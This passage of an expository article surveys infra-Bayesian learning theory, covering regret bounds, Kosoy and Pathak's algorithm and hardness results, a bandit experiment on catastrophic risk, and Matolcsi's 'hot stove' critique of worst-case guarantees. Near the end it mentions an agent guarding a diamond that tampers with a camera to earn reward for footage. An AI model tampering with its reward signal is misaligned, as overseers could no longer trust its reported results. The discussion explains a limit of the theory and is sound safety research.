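ignoring constants and logarithms, if the total reward in an episode satisfies a condition that roughly limits it to 1. With 5 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, the average regret falls to 0.1 per episode after about 3.75 million episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). However, every episode starts afresh, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for one case. The possible arms form a ball, as do the possible outcomes. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that an arm and its average outcome must satisfy. The equations must not be too close to tangent to the ball of outcomes, because the regret bound worsens as they get closer. The learner keeps a region of outcomes that it considers possible, and plays the arm with the best worst case, allowing outcomes outside the region at a penalty.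 It enlarges the region when the average outcome strays too far from it, which happens only about log T times. The regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate.

Small changes to this problem make it NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. Choosing the best arm is then hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which choosing is easy but learning is still hard. An efficient general-purpose version would therefore need special structure that nobody has identified.

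*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) also gives a result for pure prediction, in a setting where the learner can predict several labels at once. A prediction is correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible bound on mistakes over N rounds is a constant, √N or N, depending on the hypothesis class, and when it is N the learner may be wrong nearly every time.

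### The cost of preparing for the worst

Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for problems without changing states. In one experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with an estimate of the probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one.

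| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expecting 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for the actual world, not against a worst-case guarantee. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a badly wrong estimate caused, but a Bayesian agent with the right estimate did equally well. In safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls. The experiment specified in advance exactly what the danger might be, so it didn't test whether an agent could protect itself against a danger missing from its hypotheses.

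### The hot stove

Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees are "pretty weak", although the theory may be a step toward better ones. They are weak because a worst-case guarantee permits foolish behavior when things go well. In Matolcsi's story, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand but has no model of the rest of its life. When enough unexplained good things happen, the guarantee does not rule out the agent touching the stove.

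For example, suppose touching the stove adds 1 to the agent's loss, an unlucky day adds 3 and a lucky day adds nothing. The agent's only hypothesis is that the stove burns and that any day may be lucky or unlucky. The best loss it can guarantee is then 3 a day. A policy of touching the stove on the day after each lucky one has the same worst case, because each lucky day spares the agent 3 and leads to an extra loss of only 1. The policy therefore has no regret. Yet if every day is lucky, the agent burns its hand every day from the second one on.

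A more informative hypothesis can exclude such policies without being a complete description. Matolcsi's example uses square-free numbers, those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. Suppose the unlucky days are those with square-free numbers, about 61% of all days, and a policy touches the stove every day for as long as this pattern holds. It loses about 2.82 a day, which is within the guaranteed maximum of 3. Now add the hypothesis that all days divisible by 4 or 9 are lucky. This explains only part of the pattern, but it lowers the guaranteed maximum loss to 2 a day. The policy then has a regret of 0.82 a day, so the agent may no longer use it. A classical learner whose hypotheses are all complete finite-state models has no such protection, because none of them predicts the square-free pattern.

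The open question is whether a hypothesis class small enough for an agent to use could explain enough of the good luck in a real environment. One proposal is to add hypotheses that limit how bad unmodelled events are on average. Matolcsi objects that a limit on the average over any fixed period fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer. He also objects that an agent can't test a limit on the average over its whole life until much of that life is over.

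Matolcsi also points out that Bayesian learning handles part of the original problem. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that an idealized predictor with a simplicity prior over all computable sequences eventually predicts the even bits correctly if they are all the same, even when the odd bits follow no computable rule. It is an open question whether the predictor learns the right probability when the even bits are random and one value is more likely than the other. The result doesn't cover practical learners, which have to use smaller hypothesis classes.

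A commenter who defended infra-Bayesianism replied that the agent touches the stove to explore, much as early chemists did things that looked foolish to their neighbors. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already burned its hand many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't cancel what it had learned. The commenter then conceded that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms wouldn't do it without a plausible hypothesis under which it helps. The commenter also proposed requiring the agent's policy to stay optimal when a little noise is added to the environment, but found that two hypotheses can both be true while no policy is optimal for both. The commenter tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses can never be certain that touching the stove is useless. These replies give reasons to expect the behavior less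 often in practice, but the theorem remains as weak as Matolcsi described.

### The assumption that remains

Infra-Bayesian guarantees still require the class to contain a true hypothesis. Including the hypothesis that anything can happen always meets this requirement, but in the bit example that hypothesis guarantees only 50%, which the agent could get by flipping a coin for every bit. The agent is therefore guaranteed a useful amount of reward only if some true hypothesis in the class is informative enough.

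In some ways this is easier to test than realizability. A single 1 in an even position refutes the claim that every even bit is 0, whatever produces the odd bits. Claims about probabilities are testable too. If each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.9, whatever came before, then the probability of seeing 850 or fewer zeros in 1,000 even bits is less than one in a million.

A regret bound lets us test a whole class of hypotheses at once. Suppose an algorithm's regret on every hypothesis in a class is at most 10,000 over a million bits. If any true hypothesis in the class guaranteed 75% accuracy, the agent should have predicted at least 74% of the bits correctly, apart from small random variation. If it scored only 70%, we could reject the claim that the class contains such a hypothesis, without examining the hypotheses one by one. A score of 80% wouldn't confirm the claim, because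 the agent might have been lucky in how the environment behaved.

As with realizability, such tests cover only what has happened so far. These theorems also assume that the reward is a known function of the agent's actions and observations. If the agent guarding the diamond is rewarded for footage of a diamond, it incurs no regret when it successfully tampers with the camera. With partial hypotheses, the agent does not need to know how a thief behaves, but someone still has to define a reward that depends on the diamond rather than the footage.

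### From theorems to trained networks

Nobody trains large AI systems with the algorithms in these proofs. In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, one participant argued that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm, including those that train neural networks, must have average regret that vanishes relative to some natural prior. The participant added that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how quickly the regret vanishes. An infra-Bayesian guarantee would also require showing that a trained network has low regret relative to a known class of partial hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues leave open how to combine their method with function approximation, which uses a model such as a neural network in place of an explicit list of hypotheses.

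Experimenters could look for such low regret by training networks to predict sequences in which some positions follow a rule and an adversary chooses the rest, then measuring regret against new adversaries. But a network could pass every test and still have a weakness, like that of the agent with the stove, that appears only after a pattern no one tested. Matolcsi grants that policies with such specific weaknesses look contrived and that training might never produce one. Ruling them out on those grounds would require a theory of which policies training selects, and that theory would be another conjecture about inductive bias.
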